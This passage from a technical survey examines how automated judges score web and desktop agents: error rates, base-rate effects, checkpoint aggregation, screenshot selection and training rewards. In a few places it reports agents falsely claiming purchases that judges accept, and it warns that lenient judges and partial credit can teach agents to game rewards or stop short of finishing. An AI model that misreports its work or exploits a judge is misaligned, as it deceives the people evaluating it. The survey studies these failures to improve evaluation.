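A judge's sensitivity is its recall, the share of successful runs that it passes. Its specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. If p is the true success rate, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

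Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The judge passes 18% of all runs correctly and another 8% wrongly, so the observed rate is 26%. Inverting the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20%.

GRADE's verdicts on the 879 runs were:

| | People: success | People: failure |
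|---|---|---|
| GRADE: pass | 188 | 86 |
| GRADE: fail | 25 | 580 |

GRADE's sensitivity was 88.3% and its specificity was 87.1%. It passed 31.2% of trajectories, but only 24.2% had succeeded, and almost a third of its passes were wrong.

With these error rates, GRADE would overstate any true success rate below about 52% and understate any above it. Correcting for this would raise Gemini 3 Flash's score from 62.0% to 65.1% and lower UI-TARS-1.5's from 42.3% to 39.0%. But the same correction would lower the score of the weakest agent, MAI-UI-8B, from 9.7% to about −4%, which is impossible. GRADE was probably more accurate on that agent than on the others, perhaps because the agent's failures were more obvious.

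A judge's error rates can differ considerably between agents. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had people label the runs of six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They compared the labels with verdicts from their own judge, WebJudge. The published percentages imply these error counts for two of the agents:

| Agent | Success: people | Success: WebJudge | False passes | False failures | Sensitivity | Specificity |
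|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 21 | 23 | 75% | 90% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 20 | 29 | 84% | 83% |

SeeAct's two success rates are almost identical, although 44 of the 300 verdicts are wrong. Using the judge's errors on SeeAct to correct Operator's score would give 74%, much further from the truth than the uncorrected 58.3%. Having people label a sample of runs from every agent in the comparison is therefore safer.

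The correction also widens the margin of error. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the margin grows by 25%, even if the evaluator knows both rates exactly.

### When successes are rare

Developers often test a judge on a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity agrees with people on 90% of such a sample, and 90% of its passes are right. Its agreement stays at 90% when successes are rare, but its passes become much less reliable:

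| True success rate | Observed rate | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |

At a true success rate of 5%, even a judge that marked every run as a failure would have higher agreement (95%). The agreement figures for ProBench and SPA-Bench had the same problem.

False passes also account for most of the difference between judge models. Sui and colleagues tried five models inside GRADE and kept everything else the same. Each recognised between 175 and 195 of the 213 successes, but Gemini 3 Pro wrongly passed 86 failures and GPT-4o 279. With GPT-4o as the judge, the measured success rate on these runs would have been 53%, more than double the true rate.

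Cohen's kappa partly corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GRADE's counts give a kappa of about 0.69, a more modest result than the 87.37% figure.

### Adding up verdicts on checkpoints

Judging each checkpoint separately makes each question easier but gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a task has seven checkpoints and each verdict independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. With 27 checkpoints, the average in OSWorld 2.0, it is about 25%.

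When a run must meet every checkpoint, the judge's errors mostly fail good runs. If the errors are independent, a perfect run passes 70% of the time. A run that missed one checkpoint passes only 3.7% of the time, because the judge must get that checkpoint wrong and the other six right. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the judge would probably get all seven right more often than 70% of the time.

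A3's sliding window has the opposite weakness, because a run gets credit for a state if the judge reports seeing it in just one window. If the judge wrongly reports seeing an absent state in 1% of windows, a run with ten windows has about a 10% chance of getting undeserved credit for that state. With 300 windows, the chance rises to 95%, again assuming independent errors. A rule that works on short phone tasks could therefore be far too lenient on long ones.

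The list of checkpoints can itself introduce errors. Rosset and colleagues found that models often invent requirements that the user never stated. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, writes its list before it receives the run, so it can't tailor the requirements to what the agent did. They also try to keep the items independent, so that the agent doesn't lose points on several items for one early mistake. They informally estimate that better lists accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during development.

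### Choosing which screenshots to show

The simplest judges read either the last screenshot alone, which misses earlier evidence, or every screenshot, which can bury the relevant ones. Xue and colleagues found that both kinds agreed less with human judgments as Operator's runs got longer. Some of those runs had more than 100 screenshots.

WebJudge lists the task's key requirements, rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and gives the judge the highest-rated ones along with the agent's actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 79.5% for a judge that saw only the last screenshot and 78.7% for one that saw them all. A version that uses a small trained model to select screenshots reached 87.0% and needs only two calls to a large model per run, however long the run is.

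The Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each requirement, so that the evidence for one can't crowd out the evidence for another. Rosset and colleagues compared it with WebJudge and with the judge from WebVoyager, an older web benchmark. The table covers 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B:

| Judge | Model | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
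| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

A newer model improved the older judges, but not enough to match the Universal Verifier. It rarely accepted failed runs, but the Universal Verifier also rejected almost a third of successful ones. The percentages suggest the sample had only 17 successes, so the rejection rate for successful runs is very uncertain. A judge this strict might suit someone choosing runs to train on, but it would underrate an agent that usually succeeds.

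WebJudge with o4-mini judged only 64% of these runs correctly, down from 85.7% in an earlier test on the same benchmark. The agent and the annotators were different, and the websites may have changed. Whatever the cause, a judge's published accuracy may not hold for a new agent, even on the same benchmark.

The choice of judge can greatly affect published scores. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. For GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. The true rates probably lie in between, since the benchmark's judge tends to be too lenient and the Universal Verifier too strict.

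### Reading the changes between screens

A judge that has the right screenshots must still understand what changed between them. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, tested eight models on this skill with 2,013 examples from recordings of office work on Linux. In one test, the model puts three shuffled screenshots from the same recording in order. The best result was 65.1%, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six possible orders.

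In the other test, the model sees the screen before and after one action and has to identify the action. The models did much better on clicks than on other actions. The best F1 score was 0.96 for clicks but about 0.75 for drags, and the best model named the exact keyboard shortcut only 46.4% of the time. Some shortcuts, such as the one for saving a file, may change only a single character in the title bar.

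Unlike these models, real judges usually see the screenshots in order and often get a list of actions. But Pillai and colleagues removed pairs that didn't clearly show what had happened, and a real trajectory will contain many of those. The results are a good reason to give the judge the action record as well as the screenshots. If the agent pressed Ctrl+S, the record shows it even if the screen barely changed.

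The recording still can't prove that the save worked. *ProRe* (2025) proposes sending a second agent to look for more evidence after the run, for example by reopening the file. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lets the judge abstain when the recording doesn't contain enough evidence. An abstention reflects the evidence more accurately than a guess, but someone still has to decide how to score the unresolved items.

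### Code that rejects correct work

Rule-based checks don't misread screenshots, but they can be too rigid. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks with the results of the benchmarks' own rules and of twelve model judges. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. No model judge had a precision above 70%. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the successes.

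In one WebArena task, the user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia in a full sentence failed because the code required exactly "Acadia National Park".

These errors changed the success rates on WebArena substantially:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
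| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, while both automatic methods put Qwen slightly ahead. Code-based checks aren't always this strict, since AndroidWorld's matched human judgments about 95% of the time. Many of those checks read a database, whose contents are easier to test than a free-form answer.

WebJudge later reached a precision of 82.0% on the same collection, almost matching the rules. But it marked too few runs as successful, so its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average, slightly worse than the rules' 9.8. A judge can therefore be good at selecting successful runs but poor at measuring how often an agent succeeds.

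Judges also tend to accept the agent's claims as true. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge credited it with a purchase. Xue and colleagues leave the agent's final message out of WebJudge's evidence because it often contains false claims.

Detecting side effects was even harder. When Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, only about 7% of its warnings were correct. GRADE's written prohibitions make the question more specific, but they cover only the harms someone anticipated.

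### When people disagree

All these accuracy figures treat human labels as the truth, but those labels can be wrong. Two experts in Lù and colleagues' study agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both labelled. Rosset and colleagues later reviewed 30 of the runs labelled as successes and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines. If the labels are that uncertain, a judge's precision of 70% depends partly on whose standard was used to label the runs.

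Sui and colleagues asked five non-experts to judge 100 visually ambiguous runs. They agreed with the expert labels on 49–60% of the runs without the written rules and on 56–67% with them. GRADE scored 72% without the rules and 73% with them. The researchers claim that the rules effectively remove subjective ambiguity, but the non-experts agreed with each other less often with the rules (70% on average) than without them (74%).

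People also agree less about process than about results. In Rosset and colleagues' study, kappa between annotators was 0.53–0.57 for whether the task was done and 0.36–0.45 for how well the agent had worked. The Universal Verifier's kappa with people was similar, at 0.58 and 0.43. When annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes they had missed, or its reasoning may simply have persuaded them.

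### Checkpoints as training rewards

Partial scores are useful as training rewards because they distinguish between failed attempts, as in *Qwen-CUA*. *T1* (2026), which trains command-line agents, switched to rewarding the number of checks passed because many tasks were too hard for the agent to complete.

*ProCredit* (2026) measures progress as the share of checks passed, excluding any that pass before the agent starts, so doing nothing earns no credit. Progress falls if the agent undoes earlier work. In one example, an agent earns progress credit for changing an alarm's time and turning off the "Gym" alarm, but it gets no completion reward because the "Work" alarm is still on.

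The evidence that partial credit improves training is encouraging but thin. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, a 2026 paper on coding agents that don't use a screen, a 30-billion-parameter model won medals in 27.3% of competitions when its training rewarded milestones, compared with 13.6% when the reward was mainly for top results. These percentages are consistent with a test of 22 competitions, which would mean six medals compared with three.

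Partial credit can also teach an agent not to finish. Suppose an agent has met six of a task's seven conditions by filling in a form, and only has to submit it. Submitting completes the task with probability q. Otherwise, an error clears part of the form and leaves only three conditions met. With partial credit alone, stopping gives a reward of 6/7, so submitting raises the expected reward only if q is above 75%. If half the reward depends on completion, the threshold falls to 27%. If only finished tasks are rewarded, submitting is worthwhile whenever q is above zero.

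*VH-GPO* (2026) avoids this incentive on WebShop, a simulated shop that gives partial credit for buying a product that meets some of the user's requirements. In training, it rewards only a completed purchase that meets every requirement, though it still reports the partial score when testing the agent. *ClawGUI* (2026) gets more detailed feedback without checkpoints by grouping steps that start from the same screen in different attempts and comparing how those attempts turned out. This raised success on a set of phone tasks from 14.5% to 17.1%.

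False passes are especially harmful in training because new agents rarely succeed. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, the 90% judge from the earlier example would give about eleven of every twelve rewards to failed runs. The agent could then learn whatever behaviour misleads the judge.

*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how a judge's accuracy affects the agents trained with it. Its judge compares the current screen with a screenshot of the finished task in which the important elements are marked. This judge was right on 92.1% of recorded runs, while an older judge using the same model was right on 76.8% and passed many failed runs. Agents trained with the older judge received higher rewards than they deserved and did worse when tested.

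Zhang and colleagues also compared training with their judge to training with AndroidWorld's code. The agent's success rate was 26.7% before training, 30.2% after training with the judge and 32.8% after training with the code. The difference between the judge and the code is only three of the 116 test tasks, and 42 of those 116 were also used for training. The judge is particularly weak on tasks that ask a question. It runs after every step, so it may reward the agent as soon as the answer appears on the screen, before the agent has told the user anything.
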